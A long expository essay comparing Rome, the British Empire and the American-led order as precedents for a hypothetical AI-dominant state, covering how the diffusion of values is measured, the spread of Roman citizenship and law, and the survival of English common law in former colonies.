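# Rome, Britain and America as Historical Comparisons for a Single AI-Dominant State

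## What is a hegemonic order, and how can its influence on values be measured?

A hegemonic order is a set of rules and relations among many societies that one dominant power leads, either by ruling them directly or by influencing states that remain formally independent. Rome led one around the Mediterranean for more than six centuries. Britain led a much larger one, which reached every inhabited continent, in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and the United States has led another since 1945. Some of each power's law, language and political values spread to other societies. Social scientists call this diffusion, whatever route it takes. Its extent is hard to measure, because a society can keep a law for decades while hardly anyone obeys it or believes in it.

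### Empire and hegemony

Empire, in the simplest sense, is direct rule over another society, while hegemony is leadership of states that keep their own governments and could, at least on paper, refuse. Scholars disagree about where one ends and the other begins. The historian Timothy Parsons reserves the word empire for overt, formal, direct and authoritarian rule, and concludes that no empires exist today and that the United States is not one. The political scientist Michael Doyle used a broader definition in his book *Empires* (1986). As quoted in Wikisum's *Doyle*, a set of old student notes, it requires one state to control the "effective political sovereignty" of another society, formally or informally. The control must also last about ten to twenty years. An extract from Doyle on the website Postcolonial Brittany adds that it covers both the internal and the external policy of the weaker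 society. A state that steers its allies' foreign policy while they write their own domestic laws does not have an empire by that test.

Another political scientist, Alexander Motyl, replaced the yes-or-no question with a scale. War on the Rocks' *Empire of Confusion* summarises the scale as running from formal through informal to hegemonic rule, according to how much effective control the centre has. One power can be at several points on the scale at once. In *U.S. Hegemony In Evolutionary Perspective*, Chase-Dunn and Zhai (2025) point out that a state with colonies can also lead a wider system beyond them, and that any lasting hierarchy needs some balance of coercion and consent.

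Resistance also works differently in an empire. Nexon and Wright (2007), in *What's at Stake in the American Empire Debate*, define empire by how the centre relates to its territories. The centre rules through intermediaries (local chiefs, officials and notables) and strikes a different bargain with each territory. Divide and rule then replaces the balance of power, the usual process in which independent states join forces against the strongest.

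Rome belongs near the formal end of the scale, although it governed its provinces through local elites. Britain spans most of it, from colonies under British governors to countries such as Argentina, where it had great commercial influence but no governor. The United States belongs mainly at the hegemonic end, but it ruled the Philippines as a colony, occupied Germany and Japan after 1945, and has used covert operations and invasions since. Nexon and Wright judged in 2007 that the United States was, overall, less of an imperial power than it had been during the Cold War.

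### The size of the three orders

| | Rome | British Empire | American-led order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Emperors from 27 BC; the western half fell in AD 476 | Late 16th century to the decades after 1945 | Since 1945 |
| Land at peak | About 5 million km² (AD 117), under 4% of the world's land | About 35.5 million km² (1920), 26% | Mostly outside US borders, so area is a poor measure |
| People | About 70 million (mid-2nd century), perhaps 30% of humanity | About 23% of humanity (1938) | Mostly citizens of other states |
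| Output | Roughly $610–700 per head in 1990 dollars; no reliable world share | India about half of the Empire's total and Great Britain 37% (1870) | US alone: 40% of world output (1960), 26% (1980) |

These figures differ a good deal in quality. Those for area come from atlases. *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (Taagepera, 1997) uses a working definition of a polity as a coloured patch on a historical map. Such maps overstate how much land empires controlled. In 1800, European powers claimed about a fifth of the Earth's land surface without effectively controlling it.

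The Roman economic figures are reconstructions. In *The Size of the Economy and the Distribution of Income*, Scheidel and Friesen (2009) call their work "controlled conjecture". One of their methods starts from bare subsistence, which they put at 335 kilograms of wheat, or its equivalent, per person per year. They add 30 percent to get the income of a landless labourer's household, 436 kilograms a head. In six better-documented pre-industrial economies, such households had between 50 and 76 percent of average income, with a midpoint of 64 percent. Dividing 436 by 0.64 gives a Roman average of 681 kilograms, and multiplying by 70 million people gives about 48 billion kilograms. Separate estimates from consumption and from wages are similar, which is reassuring, but all of the estimates rely on comparisons with later societies, and none gives Rome's share of world output.

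The British figures can be checked against *The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998), which reports that the British and French empires together held nearly 700 million people in 1938, a third of the world. The split of output between India and Great Britain comes from Wikipedia's *Economy of the British Empire*. The American percentages, from The Dupuy Institute's *U.S. versus The World (GDP)* (2018), count only the United States itself, so they are not directly comparable with figures that include colonial subjects. Much of the fall in the American share between 1970 and 1980 came from growth in Western Europe and Japan. American policy had set out to restore the European economies after the war, so the fall partly reflected the success of that policy.

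None of the three ever dominated the whole world. In Rome's day, Han China covered more land and had at least as many people. *More People, Fewer States* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) lists the empires that successively broke the record for size, which include Britain but not Rome.

### The AI-dominant state

An AI-dominant state is a hypothetical state whose lead in AI gives it economic and military power that no other state or coalition can match. The definition covers both a state that annexes other countries and one that only leads them. Whether AI could produce such a state is disputed. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal put the United States' share of the world's GPU cluster performance at about 75 percent in May 2025 and China's at 15 percent. GPUs are the chips that train and run AI models. Private companies hold most of the ability to develop new models, and Anthropic, Google and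 OpenAI are the largest sources of innovation.

The words "or coalition" set a high bar. By Harrison's figures, the British and French empires together had only 1.4 times the output of Germany, Italy and Japan in 1938. The United States in 1960 produced less than the rest of the world combined, and Soviet nuclear weapons constrained it. Rome comes closest, within its own region. Lachmann writes in *Hegemons, empires, and their elites* that no military power could directly challenge Rome after Hannibal's defeat in 202 BC. This slightly overstates Rome's dominance, since the Parthians defeated a Roman army at Carrhae in 53 BC.

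### Four measures of diffusion

Formal adoption means that a rule or institution is officially established. Practice means that people use it in daily life, and belief means that they are convinced it is right. Persistence means that any of these continues after the dominant power has gone.

A dominant power offers Arven, an invented country, a loan on condition that daughters and sons inherit land equally, and Arven's parliament passes the law within a year. Twenty years later, village land registers show that sons still get the whole farm in nine cases out of ten. An anonymous survey there finds that half the adults think daughters deserve an equal share, but most of those who do still follow custom because their neighbours do. Then the dominant power collapses and a new government repeals the law, but families in the towns, who have got used to equal division, continue to practise it.

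A historian with only the statute book would wrongly record a complete success followed by a complete failure. One with only the registers would not see how many villagers had changed their minds, and one with only the survey would greatly overestimate how much land daughters were getting.

Formal adoption, practice and belief each require different evidence. Statutes and constitutions show formal adoption, while court files, wills, contracts and school registers show practice. Belief is the worst documented because public opinion surveys began only in the twentieth century. The surviving evidence of belief from earlier periods is mostly what people chose to say in public, often in front of an official.

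Persistence can be measured only after the dominant power has gone. Taagepera found that large polities have typically spent about 130 years above half their peak size, and that this median has not changed in five thousand years. The American-led order is about eighty years old. Evidence from it can show what countries adopted under American leadership, but not yet what they would keep without it.

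### Three traps in the evidence

Dominant powers did not choose at random whom they ruled. Lachmann explains the Roman case through food. Soldiers and pack animals ate more in a week than they could carry, so an army more than a few days from home had to live off farms and storehouses. Conquest was therefore worthwhile only where settled farmers grew a surplus, and the frontier stopped at the sparsely populated German woodlands and the African desert. The provinces thus had richer farmland than the lands beyond the frontier, and towns, writing and courts might have developed faster there under any ruler.

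The form of rule could also depend on the society. On Doyle's account, as Wikisum reports it, informal empire suited societies where an established ruler with a network of clients could collaborate and survive. In tribal societies, collaboration upset the whole existing order and usually led to formal rule. Comparing colonies directly with informal dependencies therefore confuses the empire's effects with differences that existed before it arrived. The best remedy is to look for places that a power took or left alone for reasons unrelated to local life, such as the two halves of a people divided by a straight border that diplomats drew.

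Even a change that clearly followed conquest might have happened without it. *India and the great divergence*, a reconstruction of Indian output between 1600 and 1871, estimates that Indian output per head fell from over 60 percent of the British level to less than 15 percent over that period. British rule does not explain the whole gap, because Indian output per head was already declining steadily in the seventeenth century, long before the East India Company governed any large territory, and Britain's own growth widened the gap. A before-and-after comparison therefore has to start well before the conquest. The Company may still have contributed to the decline, since the same study finds a period of strong deindustrialisation in the early nineteenth century and nobody can observe an India that the Company never conquered.

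Changes in values are also hard to attribute to a hegemon. Women won the vote during the twentieth century in former British colonies, but also in Turkey and Thailand, which Britain never colonised, so the spread of women's suffrage across the former Empire is by itself weak evidence of British influence.

The poor also left few records. Scheidel and Friesen estimate that the richest 1.5 percent of Roman households took about a fifth of all income, while the vast majority lived close to subsistence. People near subsistence commissioned few marble inscriptions, and the evidence of their wages is mostly lost. The only real wage series comes from Egypt, where dry ground preserved papyrus, and in it unskilled rural workers earned little more than one sesterce a day. An influential earlier estimate of the Roman economy assumed an average wage of 3.5 sesterces, which Scheidel and Friesen regard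 as essentially arbitrary.

The bias probably makes Rome's cultural influence look greater than it was, because historians rely on the writing of people who knew Latin. Lachmann holds that Latin culture did not reach far below the elites and that Roman law meant little to common people. He may well be right, but the thin record also limits his claim, because the lack of writing from farmers in Gaul, for example, is poor evidence of what they spoke or believed.

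### What three cases can establish

Some scholars doubt that comparing past empires with the United States is very useful. In a review of two books on empire, Motyl concluded that efforts to draw lessons for American foreign policy from past empires "yield little payoff" (quoted in Cooley 2007, *America and Empire*). Lachmann is nearly as doubtful about Rome. He argues that ancient empires could dominate others only by military force. They lacked what the sociologist Michael Mann called infrastructural power, the capacity to reach into a society and change how it works, and modern states have far more of it. In his view, the fall of Rome therefore offers few lessons about the fate of the United States.

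Lachmann argues well against predicting America's decline from Rome's. His argument is less relevant to the spread of values, since he acknowledges that he says little about how domination affected the people under it. The contrast between the two cases may even help here, because Rome shows what military supremacy could spread when infrastructural power was weak.

The small number of cases is harder to fix. If a limit on influence affected only half of all dominant powers, three independent cases would still all show it one time in eight. Rome, Britain and America are not independent cases, because the United States grew out of British colonies and inherited their language and much of their law. The spread of English under British and then American leadership is largely one continuous process. Anthropologists call this lack of independence Galton's problem. If the British and American cases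 count as one, the chance of a misleading agreement rises to one in four. The result might also be different if the comparison included the Mongols, who ruled about 24 million square kilometres, nearly five times as much as Rome.

Three cases therefore cannot supply a probability, or show which of the many differences between Rome and America produced a given result. They can refute a sweeping claim such as "military supremacy always brings cultural change", because one counterexample disproves it. They can also reveal a mechanism, and researchers can then check whether its causes are still present. Rome, for example, never built a strong corps of officials in its provinces. Lachmann attributes this partly to slow communication and poor information, but mainly to emperors' fear of any governor capable enough to become a rival, a fear that faster communication would not have removed.

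## How far did Roman citizenship and law reach into the provinces?

Rome kept few officials in its provinces, yet in AD 212 the emperor Caracalla made nearly every free person in them a Roman citizen. Historians can now roughly estimate how far citizenship, a formal status, spread. They can also study how people used the law in practice, because contracts and petitions survive on papyrus and wooden tablets from places as far apart as Egypt and London. Both subjects are part of an older debate about whether Rome changed the provinces or the people there changed themselves.

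### The Romanization debate

Romanization is the older, now disputed term for how the culture of Rome's provinces changed under Roman rule. The German historian Theodor Mommsen shaped the idea in the nineteenth century, and Francis Haverfield, an Oxford historian who had worked with him on Roman inscriptions, brought it to Britain. Puddu (2020), in *Romanization, Romanizzazione*, quotes Haverfield's belief that Rome had given "gifts of civilization, citizenship and language to almost all its subjects". Haverfield treated Roman and native culture as separate, and thought that Roman culture could change native culture but not be changed by it.

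Some of those who wrote about Rome had helped to run the British Empire. *The Discourse on Romanization in the Age of Empires* (Lambert, 2024) discusses two of them, Lord Cromer, once Britain's consul-general in Egypt, and Sir Charles Lucas of the Colonial Office. Cromer thought Rome had expanded in search of defensible frontiers, while Lucas thought it a military despotism. Both believed that Rome had assimilated its subjects better than Britain had, and they attributed this to Rome's easier task. Anyone comparing the two empires today has to allow for this, because much of the standard picture of Rome came from admirers of the British Empire.

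The archaeologist R. G. Collingwood argued in the 1930s that objects from Roman Britain combined Roman and native features. Martin Millett's *The Romanization of Britain* (1990) argued that native elites took the active part, because careers in the army and civil life rewarded those who adopted Roman ways. According to Ancient World Magazine's *Imperialism, Power, and Identity (2013)*, Greg Woolf's *Becoming Roman* (1998) argued that exchange in both directions produced a new Gallo-Roman civilization in Gaul. David Mattingly wants to replace the word Romanization with "discrepant identity", which allows for people having experienced Roman rule in very different ways. In *Danielle Hyeonah Lambert* (2025), a review of Lambert's book, he finds it ironic that a work on decolonizing the subject keeps the colonial concept of Romanization almost to its last page.

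Most scholars now accept that provincials made their own choices, but they disagree about how much Roman power mattered. Pitts, in *Romanization*, reports that Millett and Woolf both think their earlier books did not question the reach of that power enough. Woolf points out that Beaker pottery spread across prehistoric Europe, with local variations, without an empire to spread it. By the same reasoning, a Roman-style pot in a British farmhouse is weak evidence that Rome changed anyone's values. Lisa Fentress replies that in North Africa, around the time of Carthage's fall, the colonizers remade existing city centres and erased their religious and civic sites. Roman citizenship and law are clearer evidence of Rome's influence than pottery, because neither could have appeared in a province without Rome.

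### The routes to citizenship

Rome had long given citizenship to some outsiders, including slaves freed by Roman citizens, but most people in Italy lacked it until the Italian allies revolted in 91 BC and Rome extended it to all free inhabitants of the peninsula. Citizenship spread through the provinces later. *The Spread of Roman Citizenship, 14-212 CE* (Lavan 2016) identifies five main routes by which provincials became citizens under the emperors and explains how much historians have to guess about each.

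| Route | Who became a citizen | An example of what Lavan had to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Army service | Non-citizen soldiers, normally after 25 years, and until AD 140 their children | 35–55% of recruits survived 25 years |
| Office in a Latin-right town | Magistrates and their close relatives | 100–120 such towns in AD 14, 600–1,000 by 212 |
| Block grant | The free inhabitants of a whole town | 100–200 towns by 212 |
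| Individual grant | People whom the emperor favoured, often with their families | 0.1–10 grants a day |
| Freeing of slaves | Slaves whom a citizen formally freed, normally at 30 or older | 10–75% of slaves were free by age 60 |

The Latin right was a halfway status that Rome gave to whole communities. Most of their inhabitants remained non-citizens, but the four or six men who held senior office each year became Roman citizens, along with their relatives. From the second century, some towns had a more generous version that gave citizenship to every member of the town council.

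Freed slaves are the hardest group to count. A slave whose master freed him informally, or before he was thirty, usually gained only Junian Latin status, which fell short of citizenship. Children born before their mother was freed remained slaves, which gave masters a reason to free women late. Romans could therefore free many slaves and still add few citizens to the next generation.

Soldiers left better records, because their discharge certificates named them and their children. *The Army and the Spread of Roman Citizenship* (2019) estimates from a database of these certificates that 0.9 to 1.6 million soldiers and children gained citizenship between AD 14 and 212. Earlier estimates were significantly higher. The five routes to citizenship were open to people who had fought for Rome, run a town, or won the favour of an emperor or a master, and none involved a test of belief.

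### Estimating the number of citizens

Earlier historians counted Roman names, mostly on inscriptions, which leave out the poor. Lavan instead built a simulation with forty-one inputs. It starts with about 1.9 million citizens in the provinces in AD 14. The provinces then had between 33 and 48 million inhabitants, of whom 6 to 20 percent were slaves, so citizens made up 4 to 7 percent of the free population. For each year from then until 212, the program adds new citizens from the five routes and Italian veterans who settled abroad, then applies natural growth.

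Lavan's best guesses for the inputs give a citizen share of 22 percent in 212. He distrusts this figure because a calculation built on some forty guesses has no known margin of error, so he gave each input a lowest and a highest credible value. Using the values that produce the fewest citizens gives 7 percent, and using those that produce the most gives 85 percent. The true figure almost certainly lies in between, but that range is too wide to be of much use to a historian.

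The range narrows because so many inputs are unlikely to be extreme in the same direction at once. Ten dice can total anything from 10 to 60, but about 95 throws in 100 total between 25 and 45. Lavan used a method called Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picked a random value for each input from within its range, ran the simulation from AD 14 to 212 and recorded the share of citizens at the end. It repeated this 50,000 times. The median result was 23 percent, and 95 percent of the runs ended between 15 and 33 percent.

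Several of Lavan's choices made this range wider than his own beliefs implied. He treated extreme values as equally likely as middling ones, although he thought the extremes were less likely. He assumed that inputs that probably rose together were perfectly correlated. He also ignored the connection between inputs when a high value for one probably meant a low value for the other, as with the number of slaves and the rate at which masters freed them.

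The weakest part of Lavan's estimate is his choice of limits for the inputs. He ruled out Michael Crawford's estimate of 6 to 7 million citizens outside Italy in AD 14, which is more than twice his own upper limit of 2.9 million. If Crawford is right, a ceiling of one third on the share of citizens could well be too low. Lavan also ruled out some much larger estimates of the total population, which would have lowered the share. On his assumptions, the share was very probably no more than a third, and this estimate is much firmer than anything historians had got from counting names.

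Citizenship was not on course to become universal by itself, either. In most runs its growth slowed during the second century, after emperors stopped granting citizenship to the existing children of most veterans and promoted fewer towns. Lavan (2021), in *Quantifying the spread of Roman citizenship in the province of Asia*, found a similar pattern in lists of officeholders and delegates from what is now western Turkey. The share of citizens may have risen at Ephesus, but it seems to have stalled at Chios and Phocaea and may even have fallen at Cyzicus and Laodicea. New families kept entering the local elite, and Roman law often denied citizenship to the children of a citizen and a non-citizen.

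### Roman courts and local law

Egypt had no independent local courts after Rome annexed it in 30 BC. All its judges belonged to a system under the Roman governor, but they mostly applied non-Roman law. Alonso (2013), in *The Status of Peregrine Law in Egypt*, shows that these judges accepted marriages between brother and sister among non-citizens, which violated a basic Roman principle. They upheld Greek and Egyptian forms of contract that Roman law did not recognise, even when Roman citizens used them. They also consulted local legal experts and enforced debts by a procedure inherited from the Ptolemies, Egypt's previous dynasty.

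Alonso finds only one clear case in which a Roman court rejected local law, after one of the parties objected to the local rule. The case appears in a later petition by Dionysia, whose father claimed the right under Egyptian law to take her away from her husband. Czajkowski and Eckhardt (2018), in *Law, status and agency in the Roman provinces*, conclude that Rome imposed uniform jurisdiction on Egypt but not uniform law. The result was legal pluralism, in which several systems of law were used side by side. This suited an administration that wanted order and revenue and had little reason to care how Egyptians divided an inheritance.

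In many Greek cities, the courts stayed local too. Kantor (2021), in *Citizenships and Jurisdictions*, analyses a letter that the emperor Antoninus Pius sent in 158 to a new city in Macedonia, probably called Parthicopolis. Its magistrates could try cases involving landowners from elsewhere if the sum was no more than 250 denarii, which was less than a legionary's yearly pay. The surviving text sets no limit on money cases among the city's own citizens. So even a small, unprivileged city had its own court half a century before Caracalla's grant.

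### Roman contracts among non-citizens

Rome annexed the Nabataean kingdom in AD 106 and made it the province of Arabia. Babatha, a Judaean woman, lived there in the village of Maoza. Her legal papers survived in a cave near the Dead Sea where people hid during the Jewish revolt of the 130s. In a contract from 128, her husband Judah acknowledged that she had deposited 300 denarii with him. The text is in Greek, which apparently neither of them could read or write.

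The contract ends with a *stipulatio*, a formal question and answer by which one person bound himself to another in Roman law. Babatha was not a Roman citizen, and the deposit was equally valid without the clause. Some other *stipulatio* clauses from the area add the words "in good faith", which belonged to a different kind of Roman contract. Babatha also kept three blank copies, in Greek, of a Roman legal action against guardians. She was disputing her orphaned son's maintenance with his guardians, but Roman law did not allow a mother to bring that action. Some adviser must have found the text for her.

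Czajkowski and Eckhardt find the same habits in the western provinces, where fewer documents survive. The best collection is about two dozen wax tablets from a mining district in Dacia (modern Romania), which Rome also annexed in 106. One records the sale of Passia, a girl of about six, for 205 denarii in 139. The buyer and the seller both used *mancipatio*, an old Roman ritual that required at least five witnesses and a man holding a pair of scales. The law reserved it for Roman citizens and a few privileged foreigners, and neither man seems to have qualified. In 159 a woman called Andueia used the ritual to buy half a house, although it was valid for land and buildings only in Italy. On a tablet from London, a slave who belonged to one of the emperor's slaves used *mancipatio* to buy a girl called Fortunata for 600 denarii.

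Provincials used Roman law even though it was not open to them and nobody ordered them to. Czajkowski and Eckhardt think that provincials expected Roman legal forms to help them before a Roman judge, impress an opponent or make a deal look secure, and that local custom then came to require these forms.

Czajkowski and Eckhardt raise two objections to their own argument. The eastern documents mostly concern family matters and personal status, while the western ones concern trade, where practices tend to standardize quickly whatever people think of the ruling power. And in Britain and Dacia, where historians know of no comparable legal system before the conquest, people may simply have found Roman law better. These choices were also not entirely free. A villager who knew that a dispute might reach the governor had good reason to write her documents for a Roman reader, even if she disliked Rome.

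### The grant of 212 and the dispute over local law

Contemporaries wrote little about Caracalla's edict. The jurist Ulpian noted in passing that everyone in the Roman world was now a citizen, although slaves were not. The historian Cassius Dio, a senator at the time, thought that Caracalla wanted to collect more tax. Ando's *Sovereignty, Territoriality and Universalism in the Aftermath of Caracalla* finds Dio's explanation unconvincing and notes that it does not match the reason Caracalla gave. However, an emperor's public reasons are weak evidence of his motives. Harper's *Citizenship and civil conflict* (2011) says that Caracalla meant to honour the gods.

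Lavan's illustrative best estimate is that the edict created roughly 34 million new citizens. It assumes that 51 million people lived in the provinces in 212, of whom 13 percent were slaves and about 10 million were already citizens. Many of the new citizens took the emperor's family name, Aurelius, and used it on inscriptions. Lavan reads this as a sign that they welcomed the grant, since the law probably did not require them to do so. He also warns against equating citizenship with loyalty, because Roman citizens had led many of the provincial revolts of the first century.

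Scholars still dispute what happened to local law. *The Roman Authorities and the Local Law in Egypt* (1951) already called the question a tormented one. On one side, Harper argues that hundreds of cities gradually lost the power to regulate matters such as inheritance and slaveholding. He cites Menander of Laodicea, whose late third-century handbook advised public speakers that praising a city for its own laws was now out of date, since "the laws of the Romans are used by all".

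Kantor shows that local citizenship still mattered after the edict of 212. In 251 a Christian on trial before the governor of Asia reportedly stressed that he was a citizen of Thyatira. The papyrus of the edict also seems to contain a clause protecting the rights of local communities, though editors have had to supply many missing words.

Egyptian contracts show how both sides could be partly right. After 212, scribes there added the *stipulatio* to almost every kind of contract, including many where it had no legal effect. A document could therefore look Roman while its contents remained Greek or Egyptian, so counting Roman clauses would exaggerate the change. Lavan thinks that local practices continued and were accepted as valid under Roman law, and that the law became fairly uniform only in the fourth and fifth centuries. If so, the edict changed everyone's formal status at once, but practice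 took much longer to change.

### The revival of Roman law

The last emperor in the West lost his throne in 476. Some of the Germanic kings who replaced the emperors kept Roman law for their Roman subjects, and the Visigothic king Alaric II issued an abridged collection in 506. The version that later shaped Europe came from Constantinople, where the emperor Justinian had scholars compile the law between 528 and 534. Their largest work, the *Digest*, collected extracts from jurists who had mostly lived before the middle of the third century. Justinian said the compilers cut three million lines to 150,000.

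Justinian's armies reconquered Italy and his law applied there, but much of the peninsula was soon lost to the Lombards. Between the early seventh century and the 1070s, hardly any surviving document from western Europe cites the *Digest*. Around 1100, a teacher called Irnerius began lecturing on it at Bologna. Students came from across Europe and took what they learned home to royal courts, city governments and the Church. Nearly all medieval copies of the *Digest* go back to a single sixth-century manuscript, so this revival could easily not have happened.

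European states adopted Roman law slowly and unevenly. When the Holy Roman Empire set up a new supreme court in 1495, half of its judges had to be trained in Roman law. German courts continued to use that law wherever local rules left a gap, until the German Civil Code came into force in 1900. England kept its common law, but English lawyers still argued from Roman examples. In Calvin's Case, which concerned the rights in England of Scots born after the union of the crowns in 1603, Francis Bacon cited Rome's grant of universal citizenship. Bacon credited the grant to Hadrian, as Ando points out, although Justinian had credited it to Antoninus Pius.

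This is an unusual kind of persistence, since much of Europe had little or no continuous practice of Roman law to preserve. Lawyers chose Roman law because it was detailed, written down and prestigious, at a time when no Roman army could have forced them to. Political power still played a part, because kings and emperors liked the passages that gave the ruler's will the force of law and paid officials who could quote them. Adoption was also selective. Roman rules on contracts and property passed into European law, but Roman citizenship, which Caracalla had made universal, disappeared.

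### Christianity

Christianity, the belief that spread furthest through the empire, began in Judaea rather than Rome. For almost three centuries, Roman officials ignored it or punished people for it. It travelled along Roman roads and shipping routes, mostly from city to city and in Greek. Its best-known missionary, Paul of Tarsus, was a Roman citizen, and according to the Acts of the Apostles he used that status to have his case heard by the emperor.

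Governors executed Christians in Bithynia under Trajan and in Gaul under Marcus Aurelius. In about 250 the emperor Decius ordered people throughout the empire to sacrifice to the gods and obtain a certificate. The certificates that survive on papyrus record only that someone performed a ritual in front of officials. Many Christians complied and then asked their churches to readmit them.

Imperial policy reversed after Constantine began to favour the Church in 312, and in 380 Theodosius I made one form of Christianity the official religion. From then on, emperors used law and money to spread it, so coercion partly explains its later growth but not its earlier growth. Many historians guess that about a tenth of the empire's people were already Christian by 300, though no firm count exists. In the fifth century, as the western empire was breaking up, missionaries were converting Ireland, which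 Rome had never ruled.

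## How much of British law and parliamentary government outlasted the Empire?

Judges in nearly all of Britain's former colonies kept applying English law after independence. Roman law, by contrast, fell out of use in much of western Europe until scholars at Bologna revived it. Elected parliaments lasted less well than English law. Most colonies had one by the time the British left, but soldiers or ruling parties soon took control of many of them.

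### How English law reached the colonies

England has a common law system, in which judges develop much of the law case by case and later courts follow their decisions. Most of continental Europe uses civil law, which relies on comprehensive codes and has roots in Roman law.

In theory, the law of a new colony depended on how Britain had acquired it. English settlers in a place with no recognised ruler took English law with them, as far as it suited their circumstances. In a conquered or ceded country, the old laws stayed in force until the king changed them. The jurist William Blackstone set out the rule for conquered countries in the 1760s (the Maryland State Archives reproduces the passage). He made an exception for laws "against the laws of God", which he expected to find in an "infidel country".

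Blackstone thought most of the American colonies counted as conquered or ceded, so the common law as such had no authority there, but in practice the colonists lived under a version of it. *Why Didn't the Common Law Follow the Flag?* (Burset, 2019) describes how this happened in New York, which England took from the Dutch in 1664. The terms of surrender protected some Dutch law, but the common law began to take over in New York City within a year, and by 1691 the authorities could declare it fully in force. The Privy Council in London, which heard appeals from colonial courts, tolerated local differences but not colonial laws that were "repugnant" to those of England.

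Britain classed Australia as settled, although Aboriginal people had lived there for tens of thousands of years, and colonial courts mostly ignored their laws. The courts had a choice, because the common law had room for some local customs and for communal rights to land, as the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Recognition of Custom at Common Law* explains. Australia's High Court first accepted native title in 1992.

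Burset argues that Britain made a political decision about where to export its law, whereas most scholars have assumed that it did so wherever large numbers of Europeans settled. After the Seven Years' War (1754–63), Britain introduced English law in Senegal, Florida and its new Caribbean islands. In Quebec it kept French civil law, and in Bengal the East India Company continued to administer Hindu and Islamic law. Politicians of both parties believed that English law would attract settlers and merchants and turn a territory into a commercial society. The Whigs wanted this for every colony, but the Tories won. They preferred Quebec and Bengal to stay culturally separate, economically dependent and politically docile, though they also argued that Britain had a duty to respect the laws of conquered peoples. Roman judges in Egypt kept local law mainly because they had little reason to change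 it, whereas some British politicians kept local law in Bengal because they expected it to hold the colony back.

By the early twentieth century, the usual arrangements were roughly these:

| Territory | General law | Matters under local law | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled colony | English law from the start | Very few | New South Wales |
| Conquered or ceded colony | The earlier law, which Britain partly replaced | Often property, family and inheritance | Quebec |
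| British India | Codes that British lawyers wrote for crime, contract and evidence | Marriage, inheritance, caste and religious institutions | Bengal |
| African protectorate | English law as it stood on a fixed date | Marriage, inheritance and much of the land | Uganda |

British officials changed the local law even where they claimed to preserve it. In 1772 Warren Hastings, the Company's governor in Bengal, ordered courts to follow the Koran for Muslims and Hindu scriptures for Hindus in cases about inheritance, marriage, caste and religion. British judges came to rely on translated texts and each other's rulings to decide what the scriptures required. Some scholars Burset cites regard "Hindu law" as a British invention.

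A protectorate kept its own rulers in name while Britain controlled its government. In 1902 an order for the Uganda protectorate brought in English common law and statutes as they stood on 11 August that year. Local courts applied custom to Africans, unless a British official found a particular custom repugnant to justice or morality. Fixed dates caused trouble later in Singapore, which received English law under a charter of 1826 and where lawyers were still debating the details 160 years afterwards. *Of 'Cut-Off' Dates and Domination* (1986) discusses how a cut-off date works for judge-made law as well as statutes, and how far courts could modify English rules that did not suit local conditions. In 1993 Singapore's parliament finally listed the English statutes that applied there.

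The new states had a practical reason to keep their former rulers' legal system. Cote, in an article on how colonies received English law, points out that a new country cannot spend centuries building up its own judge-made law, but it can copy another country's code or cases. By independence, a British colony's judges and lawyers had trained in English cases, so switching systems would have made much of their knowledge useless. India did not replace its British-era penal code of 1860 until 2024, and the new code kept much of the old one's content.

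### Did the common law make countries richer?

In articles from 1997 and 1998, the economists Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny rated how well the laws of 49 countries protected shareholders and lenders. Common law countries gave investors more protection than civil law countries, particularly those with French-style law. Countries with more protection also had larger financial markets.

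A correlation like this is usually hard to interpret, because a country that chooses good laws may already have other traits that make it prosper. The four economists thought conquest had largely removed this problem, because most colonies had not chosen their legal systems. The spread of the common law therefore looked like a natural experiment.

La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2008), in *The Economic Consequences of Legal Origins*, extended the argument beyond finance. Their largest sample has 150 countries, 42 with common law and 84 with French civil law. They associate civil law with more state ownership of banks and newspapers, heavier regulation of new firms and jobs, and military conscription, and common law with simpler court procedures and more independent judges. On their theory, common law supports private market outcomes, while civil law tries to replace them with outcomes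 the state prefers. Colonial powers exported trained lawyers and ways of thinking along with the rules, and these survived even when the statutes changed.

Britain exported much besides law, including its policies on schools, public health and local government. Since nearly every colony with common law got it from Britain, a simple comparison cannot separate the effect of the law from that of the colonial power. In *Legal Origin or Colonial History?*, Klerman, Mahoney and colleagues (2011) looked for colonies where the two effects could be separated. Spain, Portugal, Belgium and the Netherlands also had colonies that ended up with French-style civil law. If the legal system mattered most, those colonies should have done about as badly as France's. Eleven former British colonies, including South Africa and Sri Lanka, have mixed systems because Britain only partly replaced the civil law it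 found. By the same reasoning, they should have done worse than colonies with pure common law.

Neither prediction held for economic growth. Between 1960 and 2007, output per head grew by 2.01 percent a year in common law countries and 1.53 percent in French civil law countries, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It grew by 2.30 percent in former British colonies and only 0.95 percent in former French ones, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. At those rates, output per head would nearly triple over the period in a former British colony but rise by little more than half in a former French one. The civil law colonies of other powers grew about as fast as the British ones, and countries with mixed legal systems grew slightly faster than those with pure common law.

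In 1960 former British and French colonies had similar incomes, but life expectancy was about 54 in the British group and about 46 in the French group. The British group also had much higher primary school enrolment. When Klerman and colleagues compared countries with similar schooling and life expectancy in 1960, the differences in growth between the groups disappeared. They found no consistent sign that growth depended on juries, on treating past cases as law, or on secure tenure for top judges.

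This result weakens the legal explanation of growth more than it supports a British one. Life expectancy depends on climate and disease as well as on colonial clinics, and Britain had often taken the healthier places. Twelve of the thirteen countries with the lowest recorded death rates among early settlers are former British colonies. Britain may also have kept civil law mainly where it was already working well, which would make the mixed systems look more effective than they are. For outcomes other than growth, such as corruption, unemployment and the size of stock markets, Klerman and colleagues found mixed and mostly insignificant results, a few of which favour the common law.

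La Porta and colleagues can also reply that they define legal origin broadly, as a style of controlling economic life rather than a set of court procedures. Klerman and colleagues accept that their findings are compatible with this definition, but they suspect that which power colonized a country is a better measure of that style than how lawyers classify its legal system. Including schools and administration in "legal origin" makes the theory harder to refute, but a country then has much less reason to expect growth from common law courts alone.

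Another problem is that, according to Burset, British politicians gave English law to the colonies they wanted to become commercial. Merchants and settlers who shared the politicians' faith in English law then invested there, so the law's success was partly a self-fulfilling prophecy. The contrast between the English and French systems may also be younger than some economists assumed. *Legal Origin?* (Klerman and Mahoney, 2007) traces it to political choices made between the mid-seventeenth and early nineteenth centuries rather than to the Middle Ages.

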